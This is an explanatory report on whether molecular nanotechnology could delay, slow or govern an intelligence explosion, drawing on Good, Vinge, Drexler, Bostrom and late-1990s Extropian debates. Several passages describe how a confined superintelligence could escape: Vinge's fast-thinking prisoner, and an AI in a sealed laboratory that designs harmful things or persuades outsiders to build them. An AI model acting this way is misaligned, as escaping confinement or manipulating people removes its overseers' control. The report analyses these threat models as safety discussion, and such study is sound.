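# Could an earlier technology slow or control an intelligence explosion?

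## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to slow or control one?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines repeatedly design better machines, so that intelligence rises far above the human level. The idea dates from the 1960s. By the late 1980s, a small circle of engineers, philosophers and science-fiction writers expected to live to see it, and many of them expected other powerful technologies at about the same time. The most discussed of these was molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build objects with atomic precision using programmable molecular machines. If nanotechnology came first, could people use it to delay the explosion, slow it down, or influence how it went?

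### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers mostly call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

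That argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than us, so Good also had to explain how anyone would build one. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had made the same argument starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. The result would be an "explosive" development in science, by which he meant one far faster than any before. He gave no rate for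 it, and neither version of the argument implies one.

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the economic value to the world of John Maynard Keynes, but added that this value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant. His forecasts were too early. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

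### Vinge's singularity

The version debated in the 1990s came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows, which past experience does little to help us predict. He saw four ways this could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large computer networks might do so together with their users, a person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counts as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his dates on its steady improvement. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

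He argued for speed by analogy with the way humans surpassed other animals. Natural selection works through animals living or dying, but humans can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. By the same reasoning, minds that run such simulations much faster than we do would surpass us.

Vinge thought nobody could prevent an intelligence explosion. Even if every government understood and feared the danger, he argued, each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also did not believe in locking the machine up, which K. Eric Drexler, the engineer behind molecular nanotechnology, had proposed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner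 would find a way out within some years, and a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

Two of these three objections depend on there being competitors whom nobody can stop. A sufficiently powerful earlier technology might be able to stop them. Vinge himself wrote that people start the process and so can steer it a little by choosing some of the initial conditions, though, as with an avalanche, it may be unclear which nudge is the right one.

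### The technologies that might come first

Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986. He meant machinery that builds products atom by atom, whereas most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is material with very fine structure. In a later edition, *Engines of creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) based the case for feasibility on the molecular machines already working in living organisms, the complex molecules chemists can already synthesise, and the principles of physics. He compared the technology's likely impact to that of antibiotics, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons.

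The central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that follows instructions to build other things, including copies of itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote Drexler's description of a factory smaller than a cell. Inside, conveyor belts carry parts between tiny machines fixed to a molecular framework. Outside, arms build a replica, an atom or a section at a time. The assembler would use physical force to supply whatever energy a chemical bond needs. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler never claimed it could build everything that could exist. Self-copying makes the idea so dramatic. In one scheme they describe, a single device in a special chemical bath becomes trillions in little more than ten hours, doubling every quarter of an hour. The operators then reprogram the whole population to make something else.

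Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. Good had already estimated that simulating all the neurons of "a whole man" would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron, though he said nothing about copying a particular person. Uploading is attractive because it copies the brain's design, so nobody has to work out what intelligence is. In the email posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge says uploading gets around most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. But an upload on a faster computer is the same mind running faster, which he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a human insight.

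People who expected these technologies within decades had better evidence for computers than for nanotechnology. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* relied on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, as did nearly all other forecasts. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short and the singularity might never come. For nanotechnology, cells showed that molecular machines can work, and Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* cited Japanese research aimed at a new technology for the twenty-first century, but neither indicated when nanotechnology would arrive. The economist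 Robin Hanson complained in 1998 that Drexler had dramatic private opinions about how soon it would come and how fast change would then be, but had not, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public.

### The 1998 discussion

The Extropians were a loose movement who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human lifespan and intelligence, and their mailing list was one of the places where people argued seriously about these subjects. Hanson complained on the list that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic for long (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). So he invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's concept in writing. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the list held an open debate from 6 to 20 September 1998. Hanson had invited Good and Drexler, but neither is among the thirteen.

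The debate still drifted, and Hanson wrote partway through that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. It did produce a useful distinction between "hard" and "soft" takeoffs. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence, and it is hard if it takes hours to months and soft if it takes years or decades. Vinge expected a very fast takeoff but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He worried most about a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence will win, spy on each other and take greater risks as the race enters its final hours. He thought this might be an extinction event.

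The most extreme timetable came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer who wanted to build a seed AI, his term for a program, possibly well below human level, that can improve its own design. He had illustrated the feedback with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that computers as capable as human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time, but they now think twice as fast, so only one calendar year passes. The one after that takes six months. The total is

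2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years speed doubles without limit.

Hanson disagreed. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, he replied that if more thinking shortened the doubling time in this way, the effect should already be visible. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not fallen to match, and no one would expect doubling the number of computer researchers next year to halve it. In his written comment, he objected more generally that people make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as the workers get smarter. Engineers had been getting better computers for decades without making Moore's law any steeper. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thinking, as opposed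 to its speed. The arithmetic therefore can't be used as evidence. But Yudkowsky cared most about quality, and Hanson could find nothing in that part of the argument definite enough to test.

Max More, a leading Extropian writer, had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he thought a sudden explosion unlikely. He observed that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. Even a very fast mind, he argued, would have to wait for experimental results, money, the cooperation of slower people and, unless full-blown nanotechnology had come first, ordinary physical construction. Large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If Hanson and More are right, existing obstacles would leave less of an explosion to slow, although people would still have to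 settle who directs the machines.

### Three aims and five premises

In this report, the "earlier technology" is the one that is supposed to arrive before superintelligence, and a "brake" is any deliberate use of it against the explosion. People who talked about slowing or controlling the singularity could have meant three different things, and a brake that serves one of these aims may not serve another.

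An earlier technology might delay the start of an intelligence explosion, for example if whoever holds it keeps anyone from building the first self-improving machine for twenty years. The explosion may still be just as fast afterward, or faster. If computer hardware keeps improving during the delay, the first such machine will have much more computing power to run on.

Slowing an intelligence explosion means holding it to a pace that people can follow, perhaps by limiting the hardware available to it, without delaying its start. Vinge distinguishes hard from soft takeoffs by their speed. A slower explosion gives people more time while it is under way, when they have a real system to study.

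Governing the course of an intelligence explosion means deciding who controls it and what it aims at, whatever its date or speed. A fast takeoff could in principle be governed well, and even a slow one could end up controlled by whoever is most ruthless. Good's proviso about docility concerns this kind of governance. In an earlier essay, he also suggested that there should eventually be only one of these machines, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

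No text from the 1990s seems to make the whole case for using an earlier technology to slow an intelligence explosion, though different people believed different parts of it. The combined proposal needs five premises.

1. **The earlier technology arrives first.** Molecular nanotechnology, or something that can play the same part, works before anyone has a machine able to begin an explosion.

2. **It changes production quickly.** A working assembler in a laboratory restrains nobody. Its owners have to turn it into large quantities of useful equipment while machines capable of an explosion are still missing.

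3. **Someone responsible holds it with a sufficient lead.** The lead is the time by which the first holder of a technology is ahead of the next. In the extreme case the holder has what the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg called a dominant technology, one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else.

4. **It can restrain AI more than it speeds AI up.** Drexler's plans for automated defences against dangerous replicating machines give some idea of what restraint might look like. But machines that can build defences can also build computers, and the proposal needs the restraining effect to be the larger of the two.

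5. **People use the time gained well.** They might learn how to make a superintelligence safe, or agree on who should build it. Otherwise the same explosion simply happens later.

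## How was an earlier technology supposed to hold it back?

Drexler produced the most detailed plan for surviving a dangerous new technology, but he was mainly concerned with runaway replicators. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote in 1998 about getting control of the singularity early, but he did not propose using nanotechnology to do it. Anyone arguing that an earlier technology could hold back an intelligence explosion has to combine their ideas, with some help from Vinge.

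### Drexler's precautions

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that either AI or assemblers could come first. Whichever did would probably speed up the other, since automated engineers could help design assemblers, and assemblers could build much faster computers. He thought both were dangerous, but most of his precautions concern a replicator that escapes, feeds on ordinary matter and multiplies until it crowds out natural life. According to Freitas and Merkle, writers had worried about self-copying machines since the 1910s, but Drexler's book was the first to discuss how to develop molecular ones safely.

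Drexler wanted a cautious group to build the first assemblers some time before anyone else did. Engineers can design and simulate molecular machines before any tool exists to build them, which he called designing ahead. A group that had prepared well in this way could turn a working assembler into useful products soon after getting one. But careless and hostile groups can design ahead too.

The leading group could then release limited assemblers, which make particular products but can't copy themselves or build anything that can. Drexler proposed sealed assembler laboratories for researchers, who need more flexibility. Each would be small enough to plug into a computer, and a researcher could build anything inside it. The laboratory would let out information but not matter, and breaking in would destroy the contents.

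The Foresight Institute's chapter on safety, accidents and abuse, from the later book *Unbounding the Future*, argues that inventive people could safely try out nearly anything without asking a committee first, because their experiments could be small and well contained. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a cube one micron on each side has room for millions of molecular components, so a few such cubes would make a large laboratory. A wall one centimetre thick is ten thousand times as wide as a device one micron across, equivalent to a wall kilometres thick for a human being. A spark of static electricity would be enough to incinerate the device.

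Somebody might eventually build an unrestricted replicator anyway, by accident or as a weapon. Drexler proposed guarding against this with active shields, automated defences that would already be in place when the danger appeared. They would work somewhat like white blood cells, with tiny machines recognising and destroying dangerous replicators. He also considered suppressing the technology altogether, but rejected the idea because the countries that stopped would hand the lead to the ones that didn't. Vinge later made much the same argument about AI.

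Drexler aimed very little of this at AI. Limited assemblers, sealed laboratories and shields all deal with replicators. For superhuman machines he proposed confinement, with people examining the results before using them. Vinge attacked this proposal with his story of the fast-thinking prisoner. The shields would also be hard to adapt to AI, because they rely on other machines detecting a replicator as it takes in material and builds copies, and a program improving its own design does nothing visible except use a computer.

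Drexler's strategy does carry over. He did not expect to stop dangerous research everywhere, but he hoped careful people would develop the technology first and have a defence running before careless people caught up.

### Bostrom's singleton

Somebody would have to own the shields and decide what they were for. The most powerful possible owner would be what Bostrom called a singleton. On 8 September 1998, he defined it on the Extropians list as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards constrain what it does. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent one would form in the not too distant future. In November he was still looking for "a really good definition" and hoped to finish a paper on the concept over Christmas.

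Despite its name, Bostrom's singleton need not be a single enormous mind or a world dictator. It could contain many independent minds, including human ones. It could have almost any goal, and his example was a singleton that lets humans and posthumans pursue their goals without coercion. It could even choose to have ruthless competition inside it. But it excludes waste on a global scale. Bostrom contrasted it with a scenario of Hanson's in which colonists race each other across space and burn up the resources they all depend on.

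A race to build superintelligence has the same structure, although Bostrom did not make this comparison in these posts. Vinge thought a ban on AI would fail because every government has rivals who would keep developing it. A singleton has no rivals, so it could spend twenty years on a safety problem without anyone overtaking it. This is probably the best reason to think that anything could slow an intelligence explosion.

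Meeting this definition would not be enough to slow an intelligence explosion, because the definition only rules out competition from outside. A world government that let its own companies race each other to superintelligence would still be a singleton, and it would reach the explosion about as soon as a divided world would. A singleton would also have to want to slow down and be able to control its own members.

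A singleton could slow an intelligence explosion only if it formed before the first superintelligence. A government with a long lead in nanotechnology might become a singleton that early, but the first superintelligence might itself be the singleton, which would be too late. When Yudkowsky suggested that people who raised everyone's intelligence in perfect step would eventually merge into a singleton, Bostrom replied on 7 December that this could easily happen without the synchronising. He was discussing how the process would end, not who might restrain it at the start.

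Yudkowsky thought people did not need to worry now about what follows the singularity. Bostrom replied in his November post that several paths might be possible and that human choices made before the last moments might decide between them. The idea of governing an intelligence explosion depends on this modest claim.

### The argument over the truck

In early December the two men argued about whether a superintelligence would be good without anyone making it so. Yudkowsky thought that if a course of action is objectively moral, a superintelligence could be relied on to see this and act accordingly. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked. He was willing to believe that a sufficiently intelligent mind can recognise what is good, but not that it would necessarily care. So he wanted the builders to give a superintelligence strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that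 places great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December, "This, in my opinion, is exactly the wrong answer." He worried that the builders might get the values wrong, or that two of the values might conflict. If the machine's definition of "human" were too rigid, people might live for billions of years forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. His deeper objection was that mistakes in the starting values would either cancel out or grow, and if they grew, nobody could say where the machine would end up. He wanted to build a machine that looks for correct answers rather than one that holds answers chosen for it. He put the chance that imposed values would lead to paradise rather than extermination at 1%, and at one in ten thousand if people also had to impose lasting restraints on human minds. He did not explain how he arrived at either number.

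They also disagreed about delay. Bostrom had written that whether delay helps depends on the circumstances at the time, and gave the state of nanotechnology as an example. He allowed that sooner might be a good rule of thumb, but said it seemed wise to take as many precautions as there was time for before something like the singularity. This is the closest he came in these posts to connecting nanotechnology with the timing of the singularity. He did not say which state of nanotechnology would favour waiting, or suggest in this remark that nanotechnology would cause the delay.

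Yudkowsky answered that a delay always does harm, and that circumstances affect only how much. He suggested replacing "Singularity" with "intelligence enhancement" and asking whether it is ever better to be stupid than smart when the world is at stake. I doubt that would persuade Bostrom.

The substitution assumes that the new intelligence will be ours, or at least on our side, which Bostrom doubted.

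Yudkowsky then compared the singularity to a truck weighing three billion tons. He wrote that we can't stop it and might get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom used the same comparison but proposed that we "latch on to it somehow", get into the driver's seat and steer it somewhere safe. He wanted to latch on as early as possible because it gets harder as the truck picks up speed.

Bostrom proposed steering the superintelligence by defining a moral system that places great value on our own survival and on our gradual change into posthumans, and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. To guard against the rigid definitions that Yudkowsky feared, people might add a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision. Bostrom admitted that a mistake could be fatal. He thought the attempt worthwhile even if favouring human survival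 were slightly immoral, partly because we want to survive and partly in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

So Bostrom wanted to govern the explosion by choosing the AI's motives, and he didn't try to change the explosion's date or speed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had much evidence about whether it could be steered. Yudkowsky's image of the truck presents the forces as too large to divert but gives no way of measuring them. Vinge said he had great sympathy for Yudkowsky's view, but he was wary of it because many successful ideologies have included the claim that something is both good and inevitable, which persuades people whether or not it is true. He added that sometimes it is true. Bostrom's answer gives a good reason to try steering early if steering is possible, but it doesn't establish that it is.

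### Stopping rival projects

The most direct way to delay an intelligence explosion would be to find and shut down every project that might start one. This would require a power with no serious rivals, a way to find the projects, and a willingness to keep looking for as long as the delay lasts. Nanotechnology might provide that dominance, and perhaps also very small, cheap surveillance instruments.

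None of the writers discussed here proposed exactly this. The closest is Bostrom's later paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, which is about evolution in general. He argues that if evolution leads somewhere terrible by default, we can avoid long-term disaster only by taking control of our own evolution, which would require a singleton. He says there is no strong reason to think that evolution does or doesn't lead somewhere terrible by default. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is disastrous by default can make the same argument about AI, but has to defend that premise separately.

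Bostrom and Vinge agreed in 1998 that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity. Vinge expected the tools and the design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. If he was right, a world with assemblers could stay at that level for a long time, provided nobody built a superintelligence.

That condition is hard to meet because nanotechnology would open a new route to an intelligence explosion. In his "nanotech-uploading argument" (1998), Bostrom reasoned that assemblers would let people upload human brains and run them a million times faster, even if nobody had worked out how to program an AI. The authorities would therefore have to watch for fast uploads as well as AI programs.

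Finding the projects is difficult too. Vinge listed some symptoms of an approaching singularity: designers of very large systems would turn from deterministic engineering to methods more like biology, the best research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and technology would cause lasting unemployment instead of merely moving jobs from one sector to another. A government might learn from such signs that it was time to worry, but not where to find the projects. A seed AI of the kind Yudkowsky wanted could also begin well below human level, before any of these signs appeared.

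### Limiting what a new AI could do

A brake might instead let the AI exist but keep it from getting physical power quickly. Bostrom's uploading argument illustrates what such a brake would have to prevent. He relied on Drexler's sketch of a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain. In one day, the best human minds running at that speed would each live through more than two thousand years and would almost certainly design better computers. Since they would control a molecular laboratory working at molecular speed, they could test their designs without waiting for human hands, build larger machines to run on, and build other machines to fetch more raw material. He thought all of this could happen in less than 24 hours.

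Without an unrestricted assembler, the uploads could still do the day's thinking, but not the construction. They would have to order parts and wait for people, and obstacles of this sort made Max More doubt that an explosion would be sudden. Drexler's limited assemblers would keep those obstacles in place while still giving people many of nanotechnology's products, and active shields might deal with any replicators an AI managed to build anyway. These measures would slow an explosion but not delay its start. Drexler argued for them as protection against replicators, so using them against AI extends his plan.

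This approach would work only if nobody anywhere connected a fast mind to a general-purpose assembler. It would also restrain only the part of an explosion that needs new hardware, because a program that gets smarter by rewriting itself can continue on the computers it already has.

The sealed laboratory has a different weakness. It keeps matter in but lets information out, which is sensible for containing a replicator, but the information from a superintelligence may itself be dangerous. The superintelligence might design something harmful that looks useful, or persuade a person outside to build it, and the laboratory's walls, however thick, would not prevent this. Vinge's objection to confinement therefore applies fully here.

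### Making people less impatient

Part of the pressure to build superintelligence comes from what it could give people. If nanotechnology gave them much of this first, they might be willing to wait. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) expected that nanotechnology in its strong form would make every commodity extremely cheap to produce and might make it possible to revive people cryonically frozen after death. Drexler had devoted a good part of *Engines of Creation* to molecular machines that repair cells and extend life. Neither offered these benefits as a reason to postpone AI, and the same passage in Bostrom lists superhuman AI among the things that strong nanotechnology would make possible.

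Cheap goods and longer lives could weaken some motives for building a superintelligence, and the appeal of this approach is that it needs no enforcement. Someone who wanted a superintelligence to cure ageing would have less reason to hurry once something else had cured it. But a government that wanted one because it feared its neighbour would still want it, and military advantage was among Vinge's reasons for thinking that nobody would stop. The added wealth might even pay for a larger programme. At most, then, cheap goods and longer lives would make a delay easier to accept for people whom something else was already holding back.

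They might also help people use the time well. In another post from December 1998, Bostrom recommended that humankind first get better at working out what to do next. He suggested education, research, amplifying human intelligence, better ways of filtering information together, and "idea futures", which are markets where people bet on disputed questions and the prices reflect what the bettors believe. He put building a superintelligence last on his list, hoping that by then people would have thought harder about what could go wrong and would know how to survive it.

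### Why Vinge wanted time

Vinge had given up on preventing the singularity, but he still hoped for a slow takeoff. His reasons appear in his replies to the critics Hanson had invited, where he wrote about what people should do in the meantime.

Vinge liked to think about the future in scenarios, because they can suggest which symptoms to look for and which strategies are safest. Hanson had complained that calling superhuman minds "unknowable", as Vinge did, discouraged people from analysing them. Vinge kept his intuition that such minds would be partly beyond our understanding, but he agreed that people should speculate about them, and said that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death". During a takeoff lasting years, people can compare what the machines do with what they had expected and change their plans, whereas in one that lasts an afternoon they can use only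 what they prepared beforehand.

A soft takeoff need not be gentle. Vinge mentioned one of Hans Moravec's scenarios, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while competition is fierce everywhere else. Vinge didn't offer a way to bring about a slow transition. He advised watching events, comparing them with the scenarios, and taking part as constructively as possible.

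## Could it arrive first and change production quickly enough?

Every brake described so far takes time to put in place, so an early date for the first assembler is not enough. Let N be the year in which someone first gets an assembler to work, D the number of years its owners then need to turn it into large amounts of useful equipment, and S the year in which someone builds a superintelligence. The proposal needs

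N + D < S.

If the aim is to delay the start of the explosion, S should be the somewhat earlier year when someone first has a machine that can start one. In a hard takeoff, the two dates are nearly the same.

People on the Extropians list tended to compare only N and S, to ask which technology would arrive first. John Clark, in a 1999 post titled *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, thought there was no way to tell, and that either would start the singularity. But D can decide whether nanotechnology is any use as a brake. If assemblers arrive in 2030 and superintelligence in 2035, a six-year deployment would finish too late. The dates also affect each other, since assemblers could build computers that bring S forward.

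### How fast could assemblers multiply?

D could be very short because assemblers can build more assemblers. Thirty doublings would turn one kilogram of assemblers into about a million tonnes (a billion kilograms), since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. A laboratory that starts with a single machine one micron across would need about fifty more doublings, because that machine would weigh roughly 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms if it were as dense as water.

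| Time for one doubling | From 1 kg to a million tonnes | From one micron-sized machine to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7½ hours | 20 hours |
| 1 day | 1 month | 2 months and 3 weeks |
| 1 month | 2½ years | 6 years and 8 months |
| 1 year | 30 years | 80 years |

The time needed to reach a production target depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the target. Making a thousand tonnes instead of a million takes only about ten fewer doublings. Nobody in the 1990s could measure the doubling time.

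The machines in Freitas and Merkle's chemical bath couldn't keep doubling every fifteen minutes until they reached a million tonnes. In the last fifteen minutes, they would have to take in half a million tonnes of chemicals and get rid of the heat from assembling them. At some point, the supply of materials, energy and cooling would limit how fast they multiply, and people would have to build the infrastructure to provide these too.

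Before that point, the doubling time depends mainly on how long a machine takes to process its own weight in material. Small machines have an advantage, because a tiny arm has only a tiny distance to travel and can make far more movements per second than a large one. Say that each kilogram of machinery makes r kilograms of product a year, that the owners put a fraction s of the product back into more machinery, and that a fraction w of the machinery wears out each year. The stock then grows at the rate

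g = s × r − w

and doubles every 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Machinery that makes its own weight every three days, and makes nothing but more machinery, doubles in about two days if wear is negligible. If the owners keep nine tenths of the product for shields or instruments, it doubles in three weeks.

This works only if the machinery can make all of its own parts. If ordinary factories had to supply even 5% of the weight, a million tonnes of assemblers would need fifty thousand tonnes of factory-made parts, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which the factories could produce them. Early assemblers might not be able to make even the other 95%. *Nano-advantage critique*, a post to the Extropians list in August 2000, pointed out that living things are the main evidence for how much effort self-copying takes. The earliest nanotechnology might not be very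 programmable, and might consist of molecular strands that lock together chemically, much as proteins fold.

So the arithmetic behind a short D is sound, but nobody knew the properties of the machine it was applied to. It also covers only how fast assemblers multiply. A million tonnes of assemblers can't be used to restrain anyone until they make something useful, and the list's longest argument about speed was about this point.

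### Would assemblers need AI to be useful?

Dan Fabulich started that argument on 11 July 2000 with *No nanotech before AI*. He asked whether people could gain immortality through nanotechnology or uploading before a superhuman AI determined their fate, and concluded that they probably could not.

Fabulich once believed that the first computer-controlled assembler would create a huge market in designs for it to build. He changed his mind after thinking about ordinary construction. Machines can already lift and fasten the parts of a building, but no builder delivers steel and concrete to a site and has robots make a skyscraper from the blueprints. Robots don't build other robots from scratch either, although the manipulators exist. Drexler had described assemblers making a rocket engine from raw carbon, but Fabulich thought assemblers would have the same limitation as ordinary robots. He saw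 no reason to expect automated assembly of any interesting large object from atoms until somebody could automate a building site.

He accepted that assemblers would attract more money than construction robots, because a working assembler could copy anything. But he was unsure how investors would get their money back, since it could also copy itself. He expected progress at the pace of robotics, "unstoppably, but gradually", and thought the problem might not be solved within the century. An AI could solve it much sooner, but then anyone trying to develop nanotechnology before AI would "have to use AI to cross the finish line".

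Fabulich claims that N may come early but D will last until AI arrives. If he is right and that AI has to be superhuman, the brake would fail. He wrote of arming a "transhuman AI" with nanotechnology and stepping back, but running a building site may take much less intelligence than that. If ordinary robotics could do it, there might still be time between useful assemblers and superintelligence.

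Clark thought the comparison with construction was wrong because atoms are much easier to work with than girders. Atoms are cheap and nobody can damage them. There are at most 92 kinds, and most things contain only about twenty. Two hydrogen atoms are exactly alike, unlike any two windscreens. A rod can be 27 or 28 carbon atoms long but nothing in between, so small errors of length don't arise. Atoms also bond in only a few ways, which Clark compared to Lego.

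Fabulich replied that Drexler imagined the machines differently. *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book, sketches levers, struts, bearings and rivets, each made of many atoms, because a designer can think about a strut much more easily than about every atom in it. Such parts can break, and they interact in complicated ways, just as large ones do. Fabulich also asked why, if small variations were the real obstacle, robots couldn't put up buildings from beams that differed by no more than one percent.

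Clark replied that workers on a car assembly line spent most of their time banging and shoving parts that didn't quite fit, and never in the same way twice. Otherwise, he argued, manufacturers could have automated the whole line in the 1950s by recording a robot hand's movements and replaying them for each car. His best example was the womb, where an embryo builds something far more complex than a car without any intelligence, because its building blocks are molecules.

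This shows that a complicated object can assemble itself without anyone directing the work. But an embryo can only become an organism whose design evolved over millions of years, and it grows in nearly constant conditions. Self-assembly would still leave the problem of designing the machine. Hanson quotes an earlier message in which Clark had already conceded that, without AI, a complex machine would be as hard to design as it was then.

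Others on the list divided the problem in much the same way. Robert Bradbury questioned whether assembly needs intelligence, since bacteria assemble themselves. He thought the "tough nut" was designing pieces that would do this. Hal Finney, whose message Hanson quotes, thought building was hard because the site, the materials and the builder's technique are all imperfect. Atomic precision might remove the last two sources of error, so that machines could attach parts by rote. Hanson agreed that a better design, or better control of conditions, can replace some of the intelligence that assembly would otherwise need, but he doubted that this would always be cheaper or that people could take it very far.

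Atomic precision can't fix Finney's imperfect site. Hanson had asked his opponents to imagine throwing "nanodust" at a river and telling it to build a bridge. Chris Hibbert added that the dust would need information about where the road should connect, how deep to sink the supports and how much wind to expect. Somebody would also have to decide whether ships need a deep channel more than a wide one.

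A technology for slowing or controlling an intelligence explosion might not require many structures like bridges, which must each be fitted to a site. Millions of identical sensors or computer parts are closer to what Clark had in mind, since a factory can make them under controlled conditions. But a surveillance system that works in every city, or a shield that works in open soil and seawater, is more like a bridge because it has to suit local conditions. Fabulich's objection therefore allows for a good deal of useful manufacturing soon after N, but much less for the systems that would slow or control the explosion.

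### Who would design it all?

Billy Brown had raised the difficulty of design in late 1998, after Yudkowsky told the list that he wanted AI quickly, mainly to beat the nanotechnologists before somebody released a runaway replicator. Brown had never found that danger plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and that a "utility fog", a swarm of tiny robots that link up to form whatever object someone wants, would have more distinct parts than all of present civilisation. He expected progress to come in "baby steps" until something broke this design bottleneck.

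His comparison probably overstates the work. The amount of design work depends on how many different kinds of parts there are, and a machine with a billion components may contain only a few hundred kinds. Computer chips are like this. But the parts also have to work together, and engineers would have had no experience with anything comparable.

Dan Clemmensen, whose *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) laid out possible routes to a singularity, went further than Brown. In January 1999 he wrote that nanotechnology without superintelligence was "essentially impossible". If he was right, nanotechnology can't come first and so can't be used to slow superintelligence. But the same message contains a reason to doubt him. He had been discussing a plan for machines to mine comets in the outer solar system, separate the carbon from the metals and build fusion reactors. He chose this plan because he thought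 human programmers could write non-sentient software for it. People who could write that could presumably also write software for an assembler.

Brown answered the next day that it depended on what Clemmensen meant by nanotechnology. He could imagine humans building an assembler and using it to make diamond-like parts. With a large engineering effort, they might go on to make drugs, new materials, computer chips and micromachines. This position is more useful than Clemmensen's because it separates what people could design for themselves from what they probably could not. It also implies that the holder of an assembler could make some useful things during D, though the assembler would be nothing like the universal factory that the doubling arithmetic suggests.

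Drexler had hoped to get round the bottleneck by designing ahead. In 2000, eight years after *Nanosystems* was published, Bradbury observed that nobody had yet produced an atom-by-atom design for a nanocomputer, although he believed the necessary software existed. He also considered a forecast that diamond-like assembly would arrive by 2010. If that was right, the engineers it needed were just entering high school, and he doubted that thousands of them were planning careers in the field. There would then be a shortage of engineers when the technology arrived, because too few people had believed in it early enough to train.

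Software could make up for some of the missing engineers. A Foresight Institute post from about 2009 argued that Drexler's prediction about automated design had come true so early that everyone took it for granted. Nobody could design a modern engineered system with pencil and paper. The post mentions a program its author wrote in the 1990s that designed a microprocessor from a description of the instructions it should execute, and by then people had stopped calling such software AI.

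This counts against the strong version of Fabulich's argument, and against Clemmensen, because machines can do a great deal of difficult design without general intelligence. It offers less reassurance about D, since the program worked on microprocessors, which engineers already knew how to make and test. Design software for molecular machines would have to rely on simulation until someone had an assembler to check its results.

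### How much would cheap manufacturing change?

On 12 July 2000, Hanson estimated how much nanotechnology would add to the economy if the designs existed and the factories worked. He treated it as a better version of the physical capital, such as buildings and machines, used in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 17% of the American economy, and physical capital received perhaps 20% of all income, so physical capital in manufacturing received about 3.5% (17% of 20%). If nanotechnology suddenly made all of that capital free, the gain would equal roughly one year of economic growth. Cheap labour in every industry, which AI or uploading might provide, would be "a huge deal" by comparison.

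In a reply that Hanson quotes, Clark objected that Hanson had counted too few of the industries that nanotechnology would replace. Clark added farming, construction and most of transport, because people would have little reason to move goods they could make on the spot. He also added much of the service industry, because people would not repair things they could replace for free. Hanson answered sarcastically that Clark's version apparently also gave haircuts and planned holidays, and compared it to asking Santa for "Nanotechnology" instead of mere "nanotech".

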